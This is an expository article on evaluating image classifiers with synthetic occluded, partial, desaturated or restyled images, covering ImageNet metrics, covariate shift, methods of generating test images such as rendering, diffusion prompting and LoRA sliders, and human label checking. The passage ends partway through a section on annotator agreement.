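# Testing image classifiers with synthetic images of occluded, partial or restyled subjects

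## Image classifiers and tests with altered images

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "suspension bridge". Developers usually score it on photographs that resemble the ones it learned from, and the best classifiers make few mistakes on these. Such scores don't measure how well the classifier recognises a subject that is half hidden behind a fence, lacks a part, has lost its colour or appears as a cartoon. To test this, researchers make such images with editing software, 3D rendering or generative models and check whether the classifier still gives the right label.

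### What a classifier outputs

Most of this work uses the label list from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs labeled by hand. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the 1,000-class subset used in an annual competition. The subset has about 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, each with a single correct label.

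For every image the classifier computes 1,000 scores, one per class. A standard formula, the softmax, converts them into positive numbers that add up to one, and people commonly read these as probabilities. The highest-scoring class is the model's top-1 answer, and the five highest are its top-5 answers. If $C_i$ is the correct label of image $i$ and $c_{i1}, \dots, c_{i5}$ are the five answers, the top-5 error over $N$ images is

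$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_j d(c_{ij}, C_i)$$

where $d$ is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. Top-1 error looks only at $c_{i1}$. The organisers adopted the more lenient measure because each photograph carries one label even when it shows several things. A picture with the label "strawberry" may contain an apple too, and a model has no way to tell which of the two the annotators had in mind.

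The competition's fixed list of classes includes 120 dog breeds but no general "dog" class, so a cartoon dog of no particular breed has no exact label. Testers work around this by merging classes. For *LAION-C*, a benchmark of heavily distorted images, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, including "dog", and averaged each model's probabilities over the member classes. A plain classifier also has no label for "none of these", so it names a class even when given a picture of static.

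### Why accuracy on photographs says little about other images

The competition's winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), while a trained human's error rate on the same task is about 5%. But the test photographs came from the same sources as the training photographs and were selected the same way, so a model can do well on the test for reasons that don't apply to other photographs.

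*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the shapes were moved elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the training images equally well (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test with the same layout can show which one the network learned.

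Classifiers trained on real photographs can also learn shortcuts. Cows mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow", and Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that fail to recognize a cow on a beach. They also describe a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label "elephant". The training procedure does not fully determine which rule a model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that one procedure can produce many models that have equally good test scores but behave very differently in use.

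Even a faithful copy of the original test lowers the numbers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new photographs from the same website and period and followed the original selection steps as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. They put most of the loss down to slightly harder images. But the order of the models barely changed, and a straight line described the relation well:

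$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

Accuracy on photographs predicts which model will do better on more photographs. It is a much weaker predictor for images of subjects behind fences or drawn as cartoons, because the rules a model might have learned give different answers on those images.

### Model families

Four kinds of model recur in these tests. Convolutional networks, such as AlexNet and ResNet, slide small learned filters over the image and combine local patterns into larger ones, layer by layer. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and combine information across all of them. CLIP was trained on pairs of images and captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, so the list of classes can be changed without retraining. Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and produce text, so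 the tester has to match each free-form answer to a class on the list. The groups overlap somewhat because CLIP's image encoder can be a convolutional network or a vision transformer.

Dedicated classifiers still lead on ordinary photographs in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which covers 625 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, reached 90.1%. The largest version of SigLIP 2, a later model of the CLIP type, reached 84.1%, and GPT-4o, a VLM, reached 76.4%. After the team relabelled the images by hand, the figures were 90.0%, 87.1% and 82.4%, so faulty labels caused a good part of GPT-4o's deficit. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the VLMs of late 2026. VLM benchmarks also share the older weakness. Most of them use everyday photographs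 much like the training data, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026).

### Shifts that preserve the label

The tests rest on a change in how images look that leaves their correct labels alone. Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its label. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define a label-preserving shift, also called covariate shift, by two conditions:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

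The first condition is that the test pictures differ from the training pictures, and the second is that any given picture would have the same correct label in either set. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) points out that, when both hold, the best possible classifier is in theory the same before and after the shift. Real models fall short of it because training minimises the average error on the training images, and rare kinds of picture have little effect on that average. An error under a label-preserving shift therefore counts against the model.

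Testing a classifier on altered images of familiar subjects differs from testing it under a semantic shift, in which the test contains classes that the model never learned. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) contrasts a system shown a bicycle for the first time with one shown familiar objects at night. The system should label the familiar objects as usual but reject the bicycle. Methods for rejecting unfamiliar classes are called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. They give each image a score and reject it if the score falls below a threshold.

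"OOD" stands for "out-of-distribution", and researchers use the phrase in both settings. Spratling (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers*, notes that "distribution" refers to the images in one setting and mainly to the labels in the other. He gives the example of a phone with a smashed screen, which a classifier should call a phone but a defect detector should flag. Similarly, the right answer for a dog without a head is still "dog" in a robustness test.

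Yang and colleagues built *ImageNet-OOD* from 31,807 images in 637 classes outside the usual 1,000, and kept their look close to that of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Recent out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors reacted more strongly to familiar classes in unfamiliar styles than to these new classes. When the team simply zoomed in on an ostrich, the classifier remained 98% confident in "ostrich", but the image's rank on two of the detectors fell by almost 40%. A detector may therefore reject a cartoon dog that the classifier would have named correctly.

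Adversarial perturbations also leave an image's correct label unchanged, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists them as covariate shifts alongside changes of style. To create one, an algorithm searches for a pixel change, usually too faint for people to notice, that makes a model err. A fence in front of the subject or a cartoon style is plain to see, and the tester can choose it before running any model. Tests with such images measure how well a model classifies unfamiliar pictures, and its accuracy on them may be far above its worst case.

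### Four alterations of one dog

Suppose a colour photograph shows a beagle on a lawn, with the whole dog in view. An alteration is a deliberate change to this picture, and its severity is how strong the change is, measured for example by the share of the dog that a fence covers. In an occlusion, something in front of the subject hides part of it. With a missing part, a piece of the subject is absent and nothing covers the gap. Loss of colour or surface detail removes hue or the fine pattern of the coat but leaves the subject complete. Restyling shows the same subject in another medium.

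| Alteration | Example | Evidence it removes | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Dog behind a fence | Outline, fur and colour wherever a slat covers them | Everything between the slats, and the fence as a sign that the dog continues behind it |
| Missing part | Dog without a head | Eyes, ears, muzzle | Body, legs, tail, coat, colours |
| Loss of colour | Dog in greyscale | Hue | Shape, fur texture, light and shade |
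| Restyling | Dog as a cartoon | Fur texture, natural shading, true proportions | The main parts and their arrangement, often in exaggerated form |

Greyscale is the easiest of these tests to interpret because it removes only colour. A cartoon changes several properties at once, so a failure on it does not by itself show which change caused the error. Some alterations also add evidence for a wrong answer. ImageNet has classes for picket fences and chain-link fences, so a model shown an animal behind a picket fence may answer "picket fence" and be marked wrong, even though the fence is in the picture.

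Occlusion and missing parts can remove exactly the same pixels from an image but affect people's recognition differently. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) briefly showed people fragments of objects, with the rest either absent or hidden behind a black surface. People recognised the objects better when they could see the surface. The fragments came from random places, which is quite different from a whole dog that lacks only its head, but the result is reason enough to score the two alterations separately.

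### When the label stops being certain

Suppose a wall hides 95% of the beagle and leaves only a patch of tan fur. The tester knows from the full photograph that the answer is "dog", but the classifier receives only the patch, which could as well belong to a lion or a rug. If all such patches in the test come from dogs, then $P_{\text{test}}(\text{dog} \mid \text{patch})$ is 1, while the same probability is far lower in the world the training images came from. The second condition of the definition fails, so the shift no longer preserves labels. Adding lions and rugs in realistic proportions would make the two probabilities equal, but then even the best possible classifier would get some patches wrong.

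Where the limit lies is partly an empirical matter. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues people chose among five categories, so that guessing would give 20%. They were right 80% of the time with 35% of the object visible, and 59% of the time with 10% visible. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, turned the general shape of such results into a formula for training. They lower the confidence $p$ that a model should place in the original label as the visible share $v$ of the image shrinks:

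$$p = 1 - (1 - p_{\min})(1 - v)^k$$

Here $p_{\min}$ is the chance level and $k$ sets the shape of the curve; they chose $k = 2$. With 1,000 classes and 5% visible, $p$ is about 0.10. The curve is only a rough guide. For five categories and 10% visible, it gives 0.35, well below the 0.59 that people achieved. It also treats all images alike, although 5% of a dog that includes an eye and the nose is far more informative than 5% of its flank.

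Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used human performance to set how much image change a classifier should tolerate. They collected answers from about 2,000 people on images with eight kinds of change, including blur, frost and noise, and estimated how strong each change could be before people performed worse. They require that a model's accuracy not drop within that range either. None of the eight changes removes part of the subject or redraws it, so testers need other data for those cases. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) adds that many perception experiments recorded response times instead of accuracy, which makes them hard to use for this purpose.

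People's ability to recognize an altered image gives a safe lower bound on the information it still contains, but probably no more than that. Li and colleagues found that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers on the distortions in *LAION-C*, so an image that people can't recognize may still contain enough information for a model to classify it.

The opposite mistake is to praise a model for never changing its answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) describes images altered so that the true label changes but the model's prediction does not. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a model built to resist small perturbations agreed with human labellers on only 60% of such images made by an algorithm and 12% of those made by people. A classifier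 that still labels the patch of tan fur "dog" may give that label to any tan fur. Testing it on patches from lions and rugs would show whether it does.

### Unfamiliar to which model

Whether an alteration preserves the label depends on the image, but whether the image is out-of-distribution depends on the model, because the term means that such images are absent or rare in that model's training data. The ImageNet team encouraged its labellers to accept photographs regardless of occlusion, so an ImageNet classifier's training data probably includes dogs behind fences but not headless dogs. Cartoon dogs are out-of-distribution for that classifier but not for a model trained on images from across the web. The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images is never sharp, and Spratling calls it arbitrary because every image outside the training set is new to the model in some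 respect.

A model that names cartoon dogs correctly may be applying what it learned from photographs, or it may have been trained on thousands of cartoons. The difference matters to someone who wants to know how the model will handle a style it wasn't trained on, but not to someone who only wants the right label.

Testers want to know how many percentage points of accuracy a model loses on altered images compared with unaltered ones, how that loss grows with the severity of the alteration, and whether it begins before people start to struggle. They also want to know what the model relies on. A large drop on greyscale images suggests that it relies on colour, and a large drop on images of headless dogs suggests that it relies on the face. The alteration may not have caused the errors, however, since a model may fail on a generated cartoon because the generator drew a poor dog. Anyone choosing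 between models most needs to know whether they rank differently on altered images than on standard benchmarks. If the linear relationship that Recht and colleagues found between accuracy on the original and new sets of photographs also held for subjects behind fences or drawn as cartoons, the standard benchmarks would already give the ranking.

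## Making the test images

The accuracy drop compares a classifier's results on altered and unaltered pictures, so it measures the effect of the alteration only if the two sets are alike in every other way. No method of making the images fully achieves this. A program that paints over pixels changes nothing else, but the result doesn't look like a photograph anyone would take. A generative model can draw a convincing cartoon beagle, but it may also turn the dog around, change its breed or move it indoors.

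### Changing the pixels

Masking is the simplest alteration. The tester draws a mask $m$ that is 1 where the photograph $x$ should stay visible and 0 where it should not, and fills the hidden area with a plain colour $c$:

$$x' = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot c$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Removing colour is just as direct. A program replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with a weighted average of the three, which gives a grey picture $g(x)$. Mixing it with the original gives every stage in between:

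$$x_s = (1-s)\,x + s\,g(x)$$

At $s=0$ the beagle has its full colour and at $s=1$ it has none.

Removing colour and masking part of an image are both easy to do and repeat, and the tester knows exactly what changed. Testers have little reason to use a more elaborate method for loss of colour, since black-and-white photographs are ordinary pictures. Masking is less satisfactory because a grey rectangle over a beagle's head looks like neither a real obstacle nor a missing head, and its flat colour and straight edges are rare in training photographs. A classifier may therefore fail because of the rectangle rather than the loss of the head. Repeating the test with other fill colours and shapes gives an idea of how much the rectangle itself affects the result.

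Pasting replaces the plain colour with a cut-out of a real object, such as a fence or a bush. If $M$ is the set of pixels that belong to the dog and $O$ the set that the cut-out covers, the severity is the hidden share of the dog:

$$\text{severity} = \frac{|M \cap O|}{|M|}$$

A tester can paste the same fence over every dog in the test and shift it until it hides 20%, 40% or 60% of each one. The main weakness is that the fence may not match the photo in size, sharpness or direction of light. Generative models can supply better cut-outs, as in *Beyond the Visible* (2025), which generated each occluder separately, pasted it in and screened the results by hand.

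### Rendering a scene

A tester can build the scene in a game engine and photograph it with a virtual camera instead of changing a finished picture. The best-known example is Photorealistic Unreal Graphics (PUG), a family of datasets that Meta AI released in 2023. Gutbier (2025) describes its two main sets in *Design and Implementation of an Unreal Engine 5 Plugin*. PUG-ImageNet covers 151 ImageNet classes with 88,328 images and varies one factor at a time: the angle of the camera or the object, the size, the surface texture, the light or the background. PUG-Animals has only 70 animals but shows each one in every combination of 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera positions, which makes 215,040 images.

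For a bachelor's thesis, Gutbier found the published PUG code incomplete and wrote a plugin that runs entirely inside the engine. It renders 28 objects from seven classes in every combination of six materials, eight camera positions, four light colours and eight backgrounds, with and without fog, for a total of 86,016 images. A tester can compare two images that differ only in the object's material, which is almost impossible with existing photographs.

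Classifiers do badly on rendered images in general. In the PUG results that Gutbier reproduces, a ResNet-50 with 81.5% accuracy on ImageNet photographs scores at most 38.1% on any rendered factor. Some of that loss probably comes from the look of the renders, so an altered render needs an unaltered render as its baseline. Gutbier uses a plain set of 224 frontal views. Even with exact control of the scene, a change may not have a simple effect. Fog raised accuracy in Gutbier's tests, presumably because it hid a cluttered background.

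The method also needs a 3D model for every class. Some effects, such as snow, are very hard to render, as Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) point out in *CNS-Bench*. Removing a part takes manual work because most 3D models are hollow shells, so someone who deletes the beagle's head must also model the surface where the neck ends. Neither PUG nor Gutbier's plugin includes missing parts among its factors.

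### Prompting a diffusion model

Text-to-image models need no 3D models. Most text-to-image models used in this work are diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise added to a picture, given the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise in it, subtracts part of the prediction and repeats this for tens of steps. A number called the seed determines the starting noise, so the same seed, prompt and settings produce the same picture again.

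The prompt acts at every step. A text encoder turns the words into a list of numbers $c$, and the network makes one prediction with $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The software then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t) + g\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t)]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $g$ is the guidance scale. A higher $g$ makes the picture match the prompt more closely.

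A tester can fill in a prompt template for a text-to-image model. "A picture of a [class]" produces the unaltered set, and "a picture of a [class] in [style]" produces the altered one. This works for any class and style the model can generate. Several benchmarks use this method, including *ImageNet-D*, which varies the background, texture and material of generated objects.

Synthetic images can show the wrong subject even before they are altered. In *Diversity and Diffusion*, Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023) used Stable Diffusion, an openly available model, to generate pictures of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A classifier that scores 80.8% on ImageNet photographs scored 68.5% on these pictures. Some prompts had produced the wrong subject. For example, "drake" gave pictures of the musician instead of the duck. After they clarified 105 prompts, accuracy rose to 72.2%.

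Lowering the guidance scale from the usual 7.5 to 2.5 then lowered accuracy to 59.2%. At 7.5 the pictures were brightly lit, saturated and much alike. Their spread, measured with CLIP, was about two fifths that of real ImageNet photographs. At 2.5 they were more varied and so harder to classify. Adding random phrases about size, position or photographic quality to the prompts lowered accuracy to 50.9%. The same classifier scored from 51% to 72% on generated pictures that nobody had deliberately altered. Comparing generated cartoons with real photographs would attribute this loss to the cartoon style, so the unaltered pictures used for comparison should come from the same generator with the same settings.

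### Learning a word for a class

Textual inversion narrows the gap between generated pictures and ImageNet photographs. It adds an invented word to the model's vocabulary and finds the numbers for that word which best describe a set of real pictures. The procedure takes a photograph of a beagle from ImageNet, adds known noise $\epsilon$, and has the diffusion model predict the noise with the invented word as its prompt. It then adjusts the word's numbers $v$ to reduce the error, and repeats this over many photographs and noise levels:

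$$v^* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, v, t) \rVert^2$$

The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, so the model's ability to generate images does not change. The invented word describes ImageNet's "beagle" images, including their usual framing and surroundings, more precisely than the class name does. It then replaces the class name in the template.

Dünkel and colleagues measured the effect on 100 classes. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 68% of the pictures made from ordinary prompts and 74% of those made from learned words. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of pictures differ, fell from 33.8 to 27.1. Learned words are therefore useful, but much of the gap remains. They also reproduce patterns common in ImageNet, such as dogs on lawns, so a test made with them can't show how a classifier performs when those patterns are absent.

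### From a yes-or-no alteration to a graded one

Adding "in cartoon style" to a prompt gives the tester only one strength of the style, set by the image model, so the tester can't find out at what strength a classifier begins to fail. Adding the phrase can also change the whole composition, even with the same seed. *CNS-Bench* uses sliders to deal with both problems.

A slider is a small set of extra weights, known as a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. For the large weight matrices of the diffusion model it stores pairs of thin matrices, and the software adds their product to the original. Dünkel and colleagues train one adapter for each pair of class and style. The original weights stay fixed, and the adapter learns to shift the model's output for the class prompt $c$ towards pictures that also fit the prompt $c_+$, "[class] in [style]":

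$$p_{\theta^*}(X \mid c) \propto p_\theta(X \mid c)\; p_\theta(X \mid c_+)^{\eta}$$

$X$ is a picture and $\eta$ a constant. After training, the tester chooses how much of the adapter to add:

$$\theta^* = \theta + s \cdot \theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

With $s=0$, the model generates an ordinary beagle. *CNS-Bench* raises $s$ to 2.5 in steps of 0.5 and keeps the seed fixed, which gives six images of roughly the same dog with the style getting stronger.

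Turning the adapter on late keeps the dog the same as $s$ changes. In the early denoising steps, the picture is still mostly noise, and the model sets the pose, outline and layout. Later steps fill in surfaces and detail. An adapter that is active from the start also changes the layout, so each value of $s$ could produce a different dog in a different position. Dünkel and colleagues switch it on only after the first quarter of the steps, when the composition is largely fixed, so it mainly changes appearance. The drawback is that a slider that preserves the outline will mostly leave out the changes real cartoonists make to proportions, such as large heads and short legs.

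Grading the strength of a change can reveal weaknesses that a yes-or-no test at moderate strength would miss. In a test with fog, rain and snow, a ResNet-50 stayed at about 95% accuracy up to $s=1.5$ and began to fail at 2.0. The strength can also change which model looks better. On painting-style pictures, a standard vision transformer led the other architectures at a low $s$ and fell behind them at a high one.

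The scale $s$ multiplies a change in the model's weights and does not measure anything in the picture, so snow at 1.5 and cartoon style at 1.5 can't be treated as equally severe. Occlusion, by contrast, can be measured as the percentage of the subject that is hidden. Models can be compared with each other at the same $s$ and style, but $s$ does not support comparisons between styles. At high $s$ the class may disappear from the picture, so the team runs an automatic filter before scoring. The sliders also take a lot of compute, as covering 14 styles and weather conditions for 100 classes required 1,400 adapters and around 2,000 hours of GPU time.

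### Editing a real photograph

Changing part of a real photograph usually gives the most realistic results. With inpainting, the tester marks a region and a diffusion model fills it to match the prompt and the surroundings, while the rest of the photograph stays the same. Other editors take the photograph and a written instruction, such as "remove the dog's head", and redraw the entire picture. The tester doesn't have to mark a region, but the editor may change details that the instruction didn't cover.

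Each edited picture can be compared with its original, which has a known label. The comparison is slightly unfair because only the edited picture has passed through an editor. In *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a generative editor removed 64% of the parts and a manual eraser removed the rest. Annotators rated visible editing traces on a five-point scale, and the edited images averaged 2.8, against 1.4 for the originals. A tester can estimate the effect of such traces by making a harmless edit of similar size, for example to the lawn beside the dog, and checking whether accuracy falls.

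### Searching for pictures that cause errors

In the methods described so far, the tester chooses the alteration beforehand. Several projects from 2022 and 2023 automated part of that choice. *Dataset Interfaces*, by Vendrow and colleagues, put words learned by textual inversion into prompts that varied the setting. In *LANCE*, Prabhu and colleagues had a language model change one detail in the caption of a real photograph and then edited the photograph to match. Metzen and colleagues searched combinations of attributes to find rare kinds of images that a classifier systematically misclassifies.

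The most bizarre test images come from *Exploring Text-Guided Synthetic Distribution Shifts for Robust Image Classification*, by Ramos, Alampay and Abu. They trained a language model to write captions that name the class but are as far as possible, as measured by CLIP, from the average of that class's ImageNet photographs. One caption describes a flamingo perched on a pile of bright balloons, staring into a void. The accuracy of two small classifiers fell by about 40 percentage points on the resulting images. Each caption changes the place, the objects and the action together, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

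A recent successor, *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), changes one feature at a time. The tester supplies real images that the model handles correctly and a tree of features that should not matter, ordered from general to specific. A diffusion model edits one feature in each image. A vision-language model then looks for what the failures have in common, and the next round concentrates on that branch of the tree. In a driving test, the rule was that the car must not accelerate when another vehicle is close ahead in its lane. The search first replaced the vehicle in front, then varied its colour and type separately, and found that trucks and certain colours caused failures. One of those colours, teal, was not in the original tree. The method assumes that each edit leaves everything else unchanged, but generative editors do not guarantee this.

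Searching for pictures that fool a classifier is a good way to find its weaknesses, but it can't measure how common they are, because the error rate on pictures chosen this way is bound to be high. Comparing models on those pictures is also unfair to the one the search targeted. To measure a drop in accuracy, the tester should decide how to alter and sample the pictures before testing, then keep every valid picture, whether the classifier gets it right or wrong.

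### Asking for absent or unusual parts

All the generative methods depend on the model drawing what the prompt describes. This is rarely a problem for cartoons, but it has been a serious one for missing parts. The longest record of it comes from informal tests by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In *DALL-E is really lousy at body parts and object-parts* (Davis, 2022), he gave OpenAI's DALL-E 2 prompts such as a rabbit with four ears. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had tried similar prompts, later repeated 17 of the prompts on ChatGPT. They allowed three attempts at each and explained the mistake after every failure.

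| Session | System | Requests | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September and October 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 17 | 16; the other was right in two of four images |
| November 2024 | ChatGPT-4o with DALL-E 3 | 17 | 13 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT-4o | 18, one of them new | 5 |

The figure of 13 comes from *Don't Ride This Bike! Generative AI's persistent trouble with compositionality and parts* (Marcus and Davis, 2024). Davis later counted 11 failures in that session, and several of the pictures were borderline. On either count, the improvement by July 2025 is large.

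Only two of the requests, a violin with no bridge and a bicycle with no wheels, leave out an ordinary part. Both failed three times in November 2024. The transcript in Davis (2024), *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, shows three nearly identical violins, all with a bridge, although the accompanying text correctly described the strings as lying flat against the body. Davis (2025), a follow-up report with the same title, describes getting a violin without a bridge on the first attempt. The first bicycle still had its front wheel, and after the second attempt Davis's only complaint was about the chain. These are single trials judged by one person, so they show that the requests had become feasible but not how often they succeed.

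Larger tests from 2026 suggest that failure is still common, at least in openly available models, though they cover excluded objects and properties more than parts. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) used prompts like "a desk without a lamp". In its human study, annotators still saw the excluded thing in 87.3% of the pictures from the two open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. On an automatic index where 1 is perfect, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027 on the same prompts. People judged the excluded thing gone about eight times as often as the automatic scoring did, so the index understates success, but GPT-Image-1.5 still scored clearly higher than the open models.

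Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) compared matched prompts on eleven models in *NegT2IBench*. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3% when the prompt ruled out a colour ("a non-red cup") instead of requesting it ("a red cup"), even though any of the other nine colours on the list would have been acceptable. In 41.5% of the failed requirements across all the benchmark's categories, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

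If the generator fails to remove part of the subject, the error inflates the classifier's score. When the generator draws a whole beagle and the tester files the image under "no head", a correct answer counts as recognising a headless beagle, even though the picture was easier.

### Why the missing part comes back

The training pictures are the most likely reason that an image generator draws a head when the prompt asks for a dog without one. Nearly every dog in them has a head, so when a dog's body starts to form in the noise, the network predicts a head too, because that would usually have been right in training. The captions help little, because people seldom mention what a photograph lacks, and so the word "head" mostly appears with pictures of visible heads. The words "dog" and "head" in the prompt therefore both make a head more likely, and the word "without" has to counteract both.

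Evidence from other unusual requests fits this account. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) asked models for scenes that break a law of nature and spelled out what the picture should show. Every model did worse than on normal scenes, and SANA 1.5 fell from 0.82 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores improved when the team replaced familiar nouns with descriptions of the same thing, which is consistent with models linking those nouns to their usual appearance. That method is harder to use here because the picture must still show a recognisable dog.

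The text encoder's poor handling of the word "not" also contributes, but probably not much. When Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the encoder of an older Stable Diffusion model with one trained to handle negation, accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The violin example also suggests that the encoder contributes little, because the picture was wrong even though the text beside it was correct.

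Gautam and colleagues found that models coped better with an opposite ("dirty" for "clean") than with "no" or "not", so a tester should describe what is there instead of what isn't. Some systems also accept a separate negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt $\varnothing$ in the guidance formula, so that each step moves away from "head" as well as towards "dog". Researchers are working on further remedies, and *Negation without Confusion* (2026) includes "A shirt with no sleeves" among its test prompts, although sleeveless shirts are much more common than headless dogs.

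Sliders don't avoid the problem, because a slider for headless dogs would learn from the model's own response to "dog without a head". If that response is a dog with a head, the slider has nothing to learn from. Inpainting can also fail, because a neck at the edge of the marked region can lead the model to draw a head. Marking a generous area and prompting only for the background, such as "grass", helps. For a small number of images, erasing the part by hand is more reliable.

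This weakness is milder in prompts for occlusion, because a scene like "a beagle behind a fence" is ordinary. But the prompt doesn't control how much of the dog is hidden, and image generators sometimes put the wrong object in front. *DepthArb* (2026) presents a method for correcting that order and includes test scenes with two to six objects. Pasting one object over another sets both the order and the hidden share directly.

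The most realistic method is thus not always the best choice, and the table gives the methods that suit each alteration.

| Alteration | Suitable methods | What sets the severity | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Pasting a cut-out; rendering an object in front | Share of the subject hidden | Mismatched light or size; an occluder that is itself an ImageNet class |
| Missing part | Erasing or inpainting in a real photograph; deleting the part from a 3D model | Which part is gone, and its share of the subject | A part that has come back; traces of the edit |
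| Loss of colour | Desaturating the pixels | Blend between colour and grey | Classes that differ mainly in colour |
| Loss of surface detail | Rendering with a plain material; smoothing the pixels | Choice of material; strength of smoothing | Outlines that blur along with the surface |
| Restyling | LoRA slider; prompt, if one strength is enough; generative editing of a photograph | Slider scale $s$, within one style | Loss of the class; changes of pose or background |

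## Checking the labels and scoring the answers

When a tester asks a diffusion model for a cartoon beagle, the picture is labelled "beagle" whatever the model drew. If it drew something closer to a fox, a classifier that correctly answers "red fox" is marked wrong. Borji (2022), in *How good are deep models in understanding the generated images?*, faced this problem when testing ten classifiers on 1,862 pictures by DALL-E 2 and Midjourney in 17 everyday categories. The best classifier named about 60% of them correctly. Borji had picked only pictures that people could recognise, yet some of the kites were hard even for people. He suspected that the classifiers caused most of the lost accuracy, but his results could not show whether he was right.

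A generated image that no longer shows the class on its label is called an out-of-class image. Such images become more common as the alteration gets stronger. Dünkel and colleagues counted them for snow and cartoon style while building *CNS-Bench*. They started with 2,966 pictures that showed their class with the slider off. At a slider scale of 1.5, 2,740 still clearly did, and at 2.5, the strongest setting, only 2,110 did. The other 29% at that setting were doubtful or wrong, and without a check most of these would count as classifier errors.

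### Checking by people

The usual check is to show people the picture and the label and ask whether they match. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked workers whether they could recognise the named object in each picture and whether the thing shown could be used as that object. The second question makes sense for a chair in an odd material, but not for a dog. The benchmark needed a strict check because it kept only pictures that four models all misclassified. CLIP had named about 94 to 96% of the full pool correctly. Keeping only the failures removes most of the pictures that match their labels but few of those that don't, so wrong labels that were rare in the pool can become common in what is left.

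*ImageNet-D* used sentinel questions to catch online workers who clicked through without looking. Each task had up to 20 images, including one obvious example of the class, one that clearly showed something else, and some that appeared twice to check for consistent answers. The team discarded the responses of anyone who failed any of these checks. Ten workers judged each image, and 679 qualified workers completed 1,540 tasks with 91% agreement.

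Dünkel and colleagues had two graduate students label each image as "class", "partly class" or "not class". "Partly class" was for pictures such as a ladybird without its spots. An image counted as out-of-class if either student chose "not class". The students were instructed to judge only whether the class was recognisable, not whether the picture looked realistic, and they saw a real photograph for reference at the start of each class.

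Annotators should also not know how a picture was edited, because someone who knows that the handle is gone is unlikely to report seeing one. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo and colleagues mixed 452 edited photographs with their 452 originals and asked three annotators whether a named part was visible, without telling them which images were edited. The models later got the same question. Twenty-one items went back for re-editing because at least two annotators still saw the part in the edited image, rated the editing traces at least 4 out of 5, or could not see the part in the original. The annotators were right on 97.6% of the edited images, but this is an upper limit for human performance because their own answers had determined which images were re-edited.

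Raw agreement can mislead, since two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

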